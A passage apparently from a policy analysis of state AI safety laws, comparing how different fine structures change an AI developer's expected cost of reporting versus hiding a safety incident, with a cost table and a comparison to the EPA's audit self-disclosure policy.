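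Fines can also affect whether a developer reports an incident. Suppose a developer discovers that a skipped test led to a reportable incident. If it reports the incident, it has a 50 percent chance of a $1 million fine for breaking its framework. If it hides the incident, it has a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined for both breaking its framework and failing to report.

| Fines | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding |
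|---|---|---|
| $1 million for each violation | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| $10 million for each violation | $5 million | $4 million |
| $1 million for the first, $3 million for the second | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| $1 million for each violation, halved if the developer reports | $250,000 | $400,000 |

Making both fines ten times larger doesn't change which choice is cheaper, but a company that hides the incident then saves $1 million instead of $100,000, which might tempt one that would otherwise have been honest. The higher cap for later violations makes reporting the cheaper choice if a court treats the missing report as a later violation without requiring a separate judgment first. A discount for companies that report themselves also makes reporting the cheaper choice.

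The US Environmental Protection Agency already offers such a discount. Under its audit policy, it can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and fixes it promptly. The company may still have to give up what it gained by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

None of the three state laws promises a similar reduction. A judge could treat an honest report as a sign that the violation was less severe, and the attorney general could decide not to sue. But a developer with 72 hours to report an incident can't be sure of either. Because the reports are confidential, the developer has somewhat less reason to worry about publicity, but confidentiality doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report to look for other violations.
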